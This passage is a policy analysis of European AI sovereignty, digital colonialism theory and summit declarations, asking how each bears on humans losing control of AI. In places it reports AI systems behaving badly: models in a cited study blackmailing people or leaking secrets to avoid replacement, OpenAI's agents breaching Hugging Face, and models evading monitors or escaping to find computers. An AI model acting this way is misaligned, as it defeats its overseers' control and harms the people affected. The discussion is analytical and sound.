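Part of this argument is strong, because the EU's influence over frontier developers depends on their wanting European customers. Juijn told the news service Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), that this incentive could disappear if compute becomes very scarce. American companies would then have little reason to keep serving Europe, and the AI Act would lose much of its force.

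Leverage gained for the sake of sovereignty does not automatically serve safety. Juijn and colleagues recommend a coalition of middle powers and suggest that it use its joint leverage "to secure access to frontier AI or to demand safer, more reliable models". These aims can compete, because a coalition that has threatened to withhold chipmaking machines unless it gets access has less left to bargain with over safety. It would also have to want safer models more than it feared being cut off. None of the five recommendations in the summary would limit what anyone may build.

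Data centres take years to build, and Juijn and colleagues expect most of the extra European capacity to come online in 2030 and 2031. In their scenario, regulators lose their monitoring tools in 2028, before most of that capacity exists. Europe already has ASML, and promises of future investment might win it some influence sooner. Still, anyone who accepts the scenario's dates has a reason to start bargaining over safety now.

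### The compute figures

The summary puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent and the United States' share at 80 per cent. The supporting numbers come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures data centres by the electrical power they can use.

| | Europe stays on its present course | Europe aims for 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute in 2031 | about 370 GW | about 370 GW |
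| Europe's share in 2031 | slightly over 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Europe's compute in 2031 | almost 21 GW | about 55 GW |

On the present course, Europe would have about 2 GW at the end of 2026, and its share would rise to 8 per cent in 2028 before falling back. The projection comes from a database of existing and announced data centres. Some announced centres may never open and other centres may still be secret, but Juijn and colleagues think these errors partly cancel out.

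The 5 per cent figure for Europe's current share may be too high. World capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and, according to the forecast, is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach 66 GW by the end of the year, and Europe's 2 GW would be about 3 per cent of the total. A lower share would strengthen the warning but make the 15 per cent target harder to reach.

The target would not necessarily speed up the AI race. Chip factories are already working close to their limits, so Juijn and colleagues expect extra European data centres to change where chips go but have little effect on the world total. The American share would fall by about nine percentage points. Most of the new chips would presumably run models that would exist anyway, which makes the proposal less risky than building many national frontier models. But if power and building permits replaced chips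 as the main bottleneck, new European sites could add to the total. Juijn and colleagues concede that data centres might come online faster that way, but don't know whether they would.

### Access with a safety pillar

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* shares much of this diagnosis. Work on it ran from May to September 2026 without funding from any company, government or EU institution, and the industry experts who advised on it had no vote. The paper treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe, whether Europe buys the models abroad or builds its own. It concentrates on buying because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

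The strategy makes safety one of its three pillars, alongside access and economic strength, whereas in Europe 2031 Juijn and colleagues discuss the dangers of AI mainly on a page about their project. A minister who opens the strategy for advice on access will therefore find safety given equal rank. Its stated aims include protecting citizens from "AI-enabled shocks" and creating robust public institutions. "Shocks" is a broad word that could cover an attack by criminals as well as an AI system acting against its operators.

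Access and safety can also conflict. A guarantee of access would need an exception that lets a company withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Otherwise, European customers would be pressing the company to keep it running. Wider access also makes it harder to disconnect a society from the models, since hospitals and ministries would come to rely on them. The safety pillar is most useful if it shapes the terms of access from the beginning, including how Europe would manage during a shutdown.

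Because they could not cover everything, the experts left out some questions they call important and urgent, including military AI and what a healthy democracy might look like once AI transforms society. The question about democracy is close to the concern of popular sovereignty. Europe could secure guaranteed access to frontier AI and run a good safety programme without answering it.

Clingendael's scenario is closer to that question. The Netherlands risks losing "narrative sovereignty" as well as digital sovereignty, because citizens absorb ideas about security, identity and norms that reflect foreign interests instead of their own democratic debate. People might still vote, but others would influence what they wanted to vote for. The scenario also includes the sentence "Human oversight becomes decorative". Sweeping automation continues with a token human presence, which is a fair description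 of passive loss of control.

Clingendael presents this as part of the problem of dependence on foreign systems, but automation on that scale could make oversight just as nominal even if every system were Dutch.

### Colonies, vassals and protectorates

The idea of Europe as a digital colony entered European politics before most of the AI debate. In March 2013, three months before Snowden's leaks, Catherine Morin-Desailly asked in the title of a French Senate report whether the European Union was a "colony of the digital world". In a Substack reply during the dispute over Europe 2031, the policy analyst Max von Thun calls the scenario's proposed building programme "Europe's colonisation by foreign data centres". Science|Business describes the scenario's bleak ending under the heading "Vassal state", while Juijn and colleagues use "protectorate".

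These words have different histories, and "colony" is the most doubtful description of the EU, which has a large market, a near-monopoly on a vital machine and its own AI law. Each word implies a foreign ruler. A colony can in principle recover control by becoming independent, but independence from a patron wouldn't help a country that kept an AI system nobody controls. Politicians who describe the danger as colonisation therefore make it harder to see that Washington could lose control too.

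### Would the remedy deepen dependence?

Juijn and colleagues propose that Europe build data centres with American providers, keep them under European jurisdiction and receive guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Von Thun agrees with them that dependence is dangerous, but thinks their proposal would make it worse. He argues that no European law could prevent the US government from using American cloud companies for spying, blackmail or sabotage. If the White House and the EU were in conflict, he expects those companies to obey the White House.

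Frederike Kaltheuner, who works on technology policy, uses the scenario itself to make a similar argument. In it, the American rationing of 2029 is a routine decision made under scarcity, and she thinks no guarantee would survive such a decision. She adds that the proposed coalition partners would be competing with Europe for the same chips, capital and energy. Juijn and colleagues could reply that Europe has less than a tenth of the world's compute when the rationing begins, and that 15 per cent would have made Washington more careful. But they forecast that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that "already owns" a meaningful share, and much of the new capacity would belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Juijn told Science|Business that ideally the data centres would be European-owned, but that this is no longer realistic.

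A government that hosts someone else's machines has some leverage, because it can threaten to seize the building or cut its power. But it has much less than the owner, who can shut down services remotely, possibly leaving the host with chips but no models to run on them.

Kaltheuner calculates that 55 GW of data centres running continuously would use about 480 TWh of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. This is an upper estimate, since data centres seldom draw full power all the time. She also expects the American companies to ask for tax breaks, relaxed environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, as they already do in US states. Because Europe would be running models developed elsewhere, it would also have to negotiate over their safety and whether independent auditors could examine them. Independent audits matter for human control as well as for dependence, which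 is probably the strongest reason to include audit rights in any agreement on access.

Von Thun wants Europe to develop its own capabilities and use access to its market as leverage in the meantime. He cites an estimate that AI companies confined to the United States would need to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers, or about $2 trillion a year. He concludes that AI companies can't do without Europe, which depends on customers being scarcer than compute. If compute is scarcer, as Juijn expects, a company that loses Europe can sell the same capacity at home. This disagreement also affects the AI Act, whose force abroad depends on the same market.

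### Hidden assumptions and a way out of the race

In *Europe 2031: A Response*, Sarah Weiler (2026) objects that the scenario's case for investing heavily in data centres rests on unstated assumptions that Juijn and colleagues should have made explicit. Von Thun illustrates the problem by opening his reply with his own scenario, in which Europe borrows hundreds of billions of euros to subsidise American data centres and the AI bubble bursts. The criticism is fairer to the economic part of the story than to the compute forecast, which sets out its sources and their limits.

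Kaltheuner lists the premises that would all have to be true:

1. AI matches the industrial revolution and spreads through society within years.
2. The leading models keep a real and lasting advantage.
3. That advantage is very valuable to the companies that have it.
4. It is also valuable to the countries that use the models, after the companies have taken their share.
5. Europe can become a leader in robotics and industrial AI.

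If each of the five premises had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all of them would hold only about a third of the time. The joint probability is probably higher than that, because the premises aren't independent. Very fast progress would make a lasting lead more likely. Kaltheuner's better point is that ignoring a real danger and spending enormous sums on one that doesn't arrive are both possible mistakes, and the scenario dramatises only one of them.

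The evidence for her second premise may ease worries about dependence but add to worries about loss of control. She cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the best models' lead has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. If this continues, models may become interchangeable, and Europe could choose among many suppliers. Dependence would then be a much smaller problem, but dangerous capabilities would also spread quickly to many developers, and more of them could lose control of a system. If a few companies stay far ahead, Europe will be more dependent, but inspectors will have fewer developers to watch.

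Some critics question why Europe should run the same AI race as the United States. An analysis from the National University of Singapore (NUS) objects that the scenario accepts a "Silicon Valley-driven definition of the AI race" and leaves the EU to compete on American terms or become irrelevant. It would start instead from the different strengths of the 27 member states. Von Thun points out that the scenario's America has mass unemployment and political violence. He suggests that if keeping up leads to this, Europe might do better to pursue alternatives, such as cheaper and more efficient models that suit its industries.

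This exit would be for social and economic reasons, and would do little by itself to prevent loss of control. Europe has no frontier developer to withdraw, and the American and Chinese developers would continue. But if Europe weren't trying to catch up, it might find it easier to support international limits, because it would have no frontier project of its own to protect. Juijn and colleagues ask whether it would still have enough influence to get those limits adopted, and von Thun's faith in the European market only partly answers that question.

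### Whether the texts changed policy

Kaltheuner makes the most direct claim about the scenario's effect. She writes that within weeks of its publication, elite discussion moved from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to "Europe needs proprietary frontier model access no matter the cost." Her testimony deserves some weight because she attended many closed meetings on the subject, though critics of a text have a reason to emphasise its influence. She also doubts how deep the new consensus is, because after nearly every meeting someone quietly asked her to explain her objections. The scenario certainly reached people, since aisafety.berlin, an AI safety group in Berlin, invited Fox to discuss it and listed coverage in the Guardian, The Economist and Die ZEIT.

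Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models the day after the scenario came out. The website AI World notes that in the scenario, country-based American restrictions arrive only in 2029. European officials who began to worry about access that June had a real example, and the texts don't show how much the scenario added to their concern.

The dates rule out some explanations. The scenario didn't shape the Commission's sovereignty package, which appeared eight days earlier. The Transformative AI Strategy's experts had started work in May. The cybersecurity plan came 26 days after the scenario, but its provision for withdrawn access matches the American order more closely than it matches the scenario. Texts may also resemble each other because the same people advise on them or work with the same ideas. Leicht, for example, gave strategic advice that heavily shaped Europe 2031's storyline.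 In response to the Commission's consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act, the American think tank RAND recommended "strategic indispensability" instead of sovereignty over every layer, with compute targets set as a share of the world total. This is close to what Juijn and colleagues propose.

Governments can also adopt sovereignty language after their priorities have begun to change. Juijn and colleagues recount that the AI summit series, which began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety, turned to competitiveness in Paris in February 2025. At the time, Donald Trump was threatening tariffs, Russia was advancing in Ukraine, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had convinced many Europeans that catching up was cheap. In the following weeks, "sovereignty" became the fashionable word in European capitals. On this account, governments were already turning away from safety when they took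 up the word, though it may then have made the change easier to defend.

Whether the Commission meets its deadlines is a better test of its priorities than its wording. The blueprint for access is due in the last quarter of 2026 and the European testing capacity in 2027. If officials deliver the blueprint on time but the testing capacity lacks money or staff, access will have taken priority in practice, even though the Commission promised both in the same plan.

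## Digital colonialism writing and loss of control

When Catherine Morin-Desailly asked in 2013 whether the European Union was a digital colony, "colony" was mostly a metaphor. Scholars have since developed a theory of digital colonialism, and most of them write about Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that technology firms and their home states extract data and labour from poorer countries and make them dependent, much as empires extracted resources. According to *Digital Bandung*, a critical essay on the theory in The Ideas Letter, one article on it from 2018 has more than 2,000 citations and another has more than 1,000.

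Digital colonialism theory matters for AI safety because a coalition representing a fifth of the world's people would need to include some of the countries the theory describes. But its main theorists have written very little about humans losing control of AI systems.

### What the new empires take

The most cited version of the digital colonialism argument comes from two media scholars, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. In *Data colonialism* (2018), they describe a combination of the extractive practices of historical colonialism with the quantifying methods of computing. *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) adds that the scale and methods of dispossession have changed since the old empires, but the drive to acquire "territory" and resources has not. The territory is now social life, which companies turn into data that they can sell or learn from.

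Couldry and Mejias compare the terms and conditions that people accept with one click to the *Requerimiento*, a text that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous Americans in a language they didn't understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face enslavement. Couldry and Mejias's theory covers rich countries as well as poor ones, since anybody with a phone produces data. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies it to developments inside the American government.

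In *Digital colonialism*, Michael Kwet (2019) argues that US companies exercise "imperial control" over software, hardware and network connections in the Global South, with South Africa as the main case. In a longer essay of the same name, Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He writes that the companies take data, cheap labour, minerals such as Congolese cobalt, and rents on patents and brands. Content moderators in India can earn as little as $3,500 a year and may be left with psychological damage.

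Kwet also explains how the dependence sustains itself. Free software licences let people study and change the programs they use, but people can't do this with a program that runs on a company's servers. The company trains better AI on its users' data, and the better AI attracts more users. This cycle can start in schools. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and children who learn on its software may stay with it as adults.

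In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that companies are driving a new form of colonialism by offering AI as a solution to social problems, where governments once used force. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map Africa's population, which the company presented as humanitarian. She thinks systems built on Western values suit African problems badly, crowd out local products, and leave the continent dependent on foreign software.

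*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses a broader concept, coloniality, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. The paper distinguishes metropoles, the centres of power, from peripheries, and examines these patterns in five areas of AI: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, product testing, AI policy, and development projects. For example, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed and tested election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

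The journalist Karen Hao brought this way of thinking to a much larger audience with *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI. In her account, the company and its rivals take the work of writers and artists, the labour of people who label disturbing text in countries like Kenya, and water and electricity from communities near data centres.

| Work | What the empire takes | Who takes it | Who loses control |
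|---|---|---|---|
| Couldry and Mejias | Data about social life | Technology companies, and lately the US government | Everyone whose life becomes data |
| Kwet | Data, labour, minerals, rents | US companies, with their government's help | People and states in the Global South |
| Birhane | Data, and the market for local products | Western technology companies | African societies |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Data, labour, test subjects, influence over rules | Companies, governments and international bodies in the metropoles | Marginalised people and developing countries |
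| Hao | Creative work, labour, water, energy | OpenAI and its rivals | Workers, artists and people living near data centres |

In every row, some people or organisations gain the control that others lose. Nobody loses it to a machine.

Some sympathetic critics think the comparison with colonialism explains less than it seems to. An essay in The Ideas Letter points out that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice their subordination, whereas most people don't notice when their data is harvested. It adds that users enjoy the services that collect their data, and that more than half of Americans profit from technology companies through shares and pension funds. The point about profits is much weaker in the Global South, where a data labeller in Nairobi, for example, is unlikely to have a pension invested in Microsoft.

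### How far the silence goes

A rough test is how the theorists use the word "control". It occurs about a dozen times in Kwet's essay, and the controller is always a company, a state or the user of a computer. The field's reviews have a similar focus. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), by Couldry and Mejias, traces a decade of related concepts, and its abstract lists racism, capitalism and resistance as the themes, but not systems that escape their owners.

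*Decolonial AI* is a partial exception. In 2017 a conference of researchers and executives at Asilomar, California, agreed on AI principles that covered autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mohamed and colleagues call both "critical issues", but object that the principles did not address where the risks to peace and security arrive first, which is in the conflict zones of developing countries, or whose values AI would represent.

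Later they devote a paragraph to technical safety. They describe the specification problem, a mismatch between what people want an AI system to do and what it does, and ask who has the power to write the specification. This is a fair question, but safety researchers worry about the next one, which is whether the system will follow the specification. It might not, even if a panel from fifty countries wrote an ideal specification and everyone affected agreed to it.

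Hao also addresses loss of control, since her book follows people at OpenAI who feared that AI might kill everyone. But she treats that fear, like the opposite belief that AI will bring abundance, as a reason insiders give for keeping control of the technology themselves.

These are only the most prominent works, and thousands of others cite them, so someone may well have connected digital colonialism to loss of control. Most of the prominent works appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when few people outside a small research community discussed losing control of AI. That partly explains why they don't make the connection, although the Asilomar principles had already raised the subject in 2017.

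African governments have also paid little attention to loss of control. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined speeches, press releases and national AI strategies, and concluded that these governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety. They link this to a wish to catch up economically. So academic fashion can't be the only reason for the gap in the theory.

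### Why the theorists leave it out

The simplest explanation is that writers on digital colonialism put present harms first. Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) makes the best case for this. Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps develop Kenya's AI policy. She calls worries about deception and loss of control "legitimate", but says that much more ordinary systems already threaten livelihoods. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal.

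This would explain why loss of control gets less space, but not why it often gets none. Orembo mentions the danger and then sets it aside, as one would expect from someone ranking priorities. Writers in this tradition do consider the future, since African work on AI risk commonly includes forecasts of job losses and carbon emissions. They leave out speculative harms, and whether losing control of AI is still speculative is disputed.

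A second possibility is that they see talk of extinction as helping the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter spread hype about imaginary digital minds and distracted from worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. Gebru and Bender aren't theorists of colonialism, but Birhane and Hao share much of this outlook.

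The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that describes its product as dangerously powerful also advertises it. But it only explains hostility since about 2022, when the companies began to make such claims loudly, so it does little to explain an article from 2018. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also weakens the suspicion, since Hugging Face had no interest in flattering OpenAI.

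A deeper reason is that the theory treats technology as an instrument of whoever owns it. Kwet defines digital colonialism as something one nation does to another with digital technology. Couldry and Mejias value the colonial framing because it shows how human beings are subjected to external powers, by which they mean people and institutions. Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that robots are artefacts through which people act, so discussing robot rights diverts attention from human welfare. On this view, a person is always responsible when a system harms people, and blaming the AI is an excuse.

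This is a sound rule for assigning blame, including for the Hugging Face breach. But a theory that assumes the owner can always stop the tool doesn't cover cases where the owner can't.

Colonial history doesn't require the assumption that the metropole stays in control. The Ideas Letter notes that companies with royal charters did much of the early conquering, and that empires ruled by delegating to local authorities. The delegates often did as they pleased. The British Parliament tried to rein in the East India Company from 1773 onwards, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion. A theorist could therefore describe AI agents as the latest servants of empire to escape their masters' control. The analogy is limited, because London could recall or bribe a governor and understood what he wanted, but it would still let the theory account for the metropole losing control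 as well.

The last explanation is that few of these writers attend safety conferences or publish where safety researchers do. Brookings' February 2025 panel *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* included Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains Africans in AI safety research, and Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies, but none of the theorists discussed above.

Attendance alone doesn't seem decisive. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, a leading AI company, when they wrote *Decolonial AI*, and they still gave technical safety one paragraph. People may also stay away from safety events because they already consider the subject a distraction. The assumption about tools explains the most, since it applies to the earliest texts as well as the latest. It also helps explain how African writers have adapted the idea of loss of control.

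### African writers who join the two

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious of these papers. Its 25 signatories come mostly from African institutions, with a few from Oxford, Cambridge and Canada. It begins by arguing that Africa has good reason to focus on sovereignty because global powers, "whether colonial states or neo-colonial tech giants", have long undermined the independence of African peoples.

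Segun and colleagues link colonialism to safety through computing power. About 75 per cent of the world's supercomputers are in the Global North and less than 1 per cent are in Africa. This forces African countries to depend on foreign AI, which Segun and colleagues call a new form of digital colonialism. The shortage also makes it hard for African researchers to run large automated tests on frontier models, a core part of what AI safety institutes do. A government that can't test a model has to trust a foreign company or institute that says the model is safe.

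This argument connects dependence with human control better than anything in the older theory, because people can't correct a fault that nobody has found. It also answers the objection that owning a system doesn't mean controlling it, because Segun and colleagues are asking for the ability to inspect models, which would be useful wherever a model was built.

Segun and colleagues discuss loss of control itself in less depth. They adopt the categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which divides risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunction. But they put it under malicious use, in a heading that also covers "militarization" and "abuse". The text below the heading is about drones, the Wagner Group's mercenaries, and the danger that armed groups in Nigeria or Mali might capture AI weapons. These are serious problems, but in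 each of them someone still controls the weapon.

Other African accounts do the same. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) uses the identical grouping. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), which covers a talk by Segun, describes malfunction as biased algorithms and health chatbots that give dangerous advice, and AI in malicious hands as "a tool for control and deception". When safety researchers worry about deception, they mean models that mislead the people in charge of them.

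Segun and colleagues doubt that the present design of large language models can overcome their unreliability, for instance in mathematics, and cite Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* in a footnote as support. That study found that models from several developers would blackmail people or leak secrets in simulated companies, often to avoid being replaced. It is much better evidence for the risk of loss of control, which their list of risks omits, than for unreliability in mathematics.

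In the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a survey of 138 countries, only 11 of the 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. Even this activity has little to do with loss of control. Rwanda's policy, for example, asks for ethical precautions so that AI benefits citizens and doesn't harm them.

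Segun and colleagues propose five measures. The first is a policy approach centred on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. The others are an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union. They don't ask for an African frontier model.

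Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* is by three researchers, including Cecil Abungu, who leads the ILINA Program and also co-wrote Segun's paper. The Brookings paper places loss of control under malfunction, as the *International AI Safety Report* does. Its recommendations to the African AI Council would create "sovereign AI safety and security capacity". Most governments use "sovereign" for chips and models, but here it describes the ability to check them. Abungu also co-wrote the 2024 paper *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, whose title is aimed at governments that leave the subject to richer states.

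Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* examines whether freely shared models could let African researchers do safety work without big budgets. Their ability to check models would still depend on what foreign companies release, because developers alone decide which parts of a model to share and with whom. Many European researchers are in the same position, so this dependence comes from having no frontier developer and not only from a colonial past.

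### Geneva, India and Latin America

Orembo reports on the debate among governments at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Scientists warned that frontier models can deceive people, while most speakers from the Global South talked about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about AI's risks.

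The minister's remark is a short version of Segun and colleagues' argument and the clearest Latin American contribution to this part of the debate. Latin Americans have given the theory of colonialism some of its main ideas, including Quijano's coloniality, but these writers have been concerned with domination by other humans. Paola Ricaurte, for example, argues that treating everything as data imposes a way of thinking on people as well as taking from them.

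Orembo separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on the institutions and societies that receive it. A model can pass every frontier safety test in London and still do harm in a country with weak courts where nobody tested it in the local language. She cites the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which describes machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

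The distinction is useful, but loss of control falls partly on each side of it. A model's tendency to evade monitors is a model risk, but whether it succeeds depends on who is watching, and a ministry with three technical staff will notice less than the developer's engineers would. The tendency would probably be the same everywhere, though it might first show up in a language or setting that the developers had never tested. African testing could therefore give everyone an early warning, which is a stronger argument for including African institutions than a claim that Africa has its own kind of rogue AI.

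*Digital Sovereignty*, an essay in the Indian news magazine *Open*, begins with superintelligence but hardly returns to it. Its opening paragraph describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who didn't help to create it. It then moves on to a Chinese company's propaganda tools, data protection, domestic models and the 18,693 graphics processors in India's national AI programme. The essay remarks that protecting Americans from AI-enabled threats "is not the same as fears about AI itself", but it pursues only the AI-enabled threats, and superintelligence ends up as an introduction to rivalry with China.

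### Who would bear the failure

The argument that joins colonialism to loss of control is stronger than most of the texts that hint at it. It can be put in steps:

1. A few companies and governments decide whether to build AI that people might not be able to control.
2. Most countries have no part in the decision and can't inspect the systems.
3. If control fails, the damage will cross borders.
4. Countries with fewer resources will find it harder to limit the damage and recover.
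5. So people who never had a say would bear the failure, and some of them would suffer more than the people who decided.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. For the fourth, Orembo cites the UN panel's finding that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of weak infrastructure, structural vulnerability and dependence on foreign technology. Segun and colleagues add that AI coding tools can find security holes in poorly defended government websites. An escaped agent looking for computers to run on might choose the same targets.

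However, the evidence behind the fourth step is about ordinary harms and may not apply to loss of control. If AI caused human extinction, Norway and Niger would suffer equally. If people lost control gradually, the countries that automate most, which are mostly rich, would probably lose it first. But poorer states have a particular reason to automate quickly, because a health service with very few doctors gains a lot from a medical chatbot. Such a service also has few people who could overrule the chatbot.

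The argument doesn't really need the fourth step, because the all-affected principle gives people a say even when the decision-makers run the same risk. Colonial history makes the complaint more specific. Mohamed and colleagues use the term "ethics dumping" for companies' export of risky practices to places with weaker protections, and note that the British Empire used its colonies as laboratories for medicine. A lab that builds uncontrollable AI would be experimenting on everyone, including the descendants of the people the Empire experimented on.

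A theorist of digital colonialism could object that this uses the theory's vocabulary without its method, which is to explain domination by showing who profits from it. Kwet, for example, can trace money from a South African classroom to a company in Seattle. Nobody would profit from a system that had escaped everyone's control, so calling the result colonial would add outrage without explaining it. A similar complaint in The Ideas Letter is that talk of empire tends towards polemic.

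The reply is right about what happens after control fails, but it is less convincing about the decision to take the risk, which has obvious beneficiaries. The companies and their home states would collect most of the gains if the gamble succeeded, and they would share the losses with the whole world if it failed. The theory already recognises this pattern, since its main cases are arrangements in which one group profits and another bears the harm. Borrowing from the theory is therefore legitimate up to the moment of failure, but describing what comes afterwards requires ideas from safety research.

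*AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* argues that African AI policy tends to imitate a story in which Africa is always catching up, and that the resulting policies control technology without giving people more say in governing it. An African safety institute that ran British tests on American models and published the scores would be an example of this. Testing in 25 African languages would be less imitative if their speakers had some influence over what the institute tested for.

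The remedies also differ. Kwet wants to decentralise technology and give people direct control over it, much as Brazil's movement for popular digital sovereignty does. For office software or a school's records, this has few drawbacks. For the most capable models, it could make loss of control more likely, because once anyone can run and modify a dangerous model, nobody can recall it. Kwet was writing about classrooms and cloud services, before that was a practical concern. Anyone who extends his remedy to frontier AI would need to explain how people could stop a system that thousands of others could restart.

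An essay in The Ideas Letter observes that critics of digital empire seldom call for digital nationalism, partly because authoritarian governments have used it most effectively. But nation-states usually followed empires, and a minister who accepts that foreign AI is colonial can easily conclude that the country needs its own data centres. The essay prefers that governments act together, as the countries that refused to join either side in the Cold War did. Its title refers to the 1955 conference of 29 Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia.

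The regional safety institute that Orembo and others propose would be a modest step in that direction, since most of the African Union's members couldn't afford one alone. It would face the same difficulty as the existing institutes, whose access to unreleased models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Britain can offer those companies expert testers and a close relationship with Washington, but the African Union has neither, so its members would probably need to make access for testing a condition of selling AI to their governments.

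## Summit declarations and joint calls

African governments that wanted to make testing a condition of selling AI would first have to agree on that condition among themselves. Governments have signed many statements about AI since 2023, and these are the most direct evidence of whether sovereignty language helps to build safety coalitions. They are easy to overinterpret, because negotiators usually cut whatever a reluctant government would reject.

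### Six texts on AI governance

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had announced China's proposal for AI governance at the Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry then published the text as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

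France held a summit in February 2025, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published its closing statement with the list of signatories. That July the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro and signed a statement on AI governance, as D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Later that month China released its foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at a conference on AI. The most recent of the six texts is the declaration from India's February 2026 summit, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published.

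| Text | On sovereignty | On human control | Who signed | Who refused, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | No clause; policies may differ with "national circumstances" | Warns of "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None of the countries present |
| China's Initiative, 2023 | Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Nobody; it is China's own proposal | Not open for signature |
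| Paris, 2025 | Countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies" | No clause; praises the earlier safety summits | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The UK, which wanted more on global governance and national security; the US, which gave no formal reason |
| BRICS, 2025 | Digital sovereignty is central to AI governance | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans", for non-military AI | Leaders of the BRICS countries | No refusal among members |
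| China's Action Plan, 2025 | "Respecting national sovereignty" | "Ensuring safety and controllability" | Nobody; published at a conference | Not open for signature |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | No clause | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No public refusal; Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are not on the list |

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text (all but Nigeria and Türkiye), even though the Bletchley text has no clause on sovereignty and the New Delhi text has none on control. Counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley text late, 21 countries and the EU signed all three summit texts. Most governments probably signed whatever the host had drafted, since Britain wanted a summit about safety and India wanted one about access and development. Brookings' *Takeaways from the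 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the Indian summit as a shift away from safety as the organising theme.

### Whether the sovereignty clause won signatures

The strongest evidence that a sovereignty clause attracts signatures comes from the United States. It refused to sign the Paris declaration, which mentioned sovereignty only in a phrase borrowed from a pact on development finance, but a year later it endorsed a text that promised respect for national sovereignty. Vice President JD Vance had already appealed to sovereignty in Paris, where he warned that buying cheap technology from an authoritarian state meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. The clause also suited American officials' offer in New Delhi of their country's chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to gain "sovereign" capabilities.

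Other differences between the two texts explain the change at least as well. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi text mentions neither, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global structures for governing AI. In Paris, Vance also spoke against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The US government declined to give its reasons for not signing, but the Law Gazette took the speech as an indication of its view of efforts to regulate AI.

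The clause also does not look like a late concession to the Americans. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before the summit, already promised respect for national sovereignty and lacked a clause on human control. But it was a revised draft, so the Americans could have asked for either change earlier.

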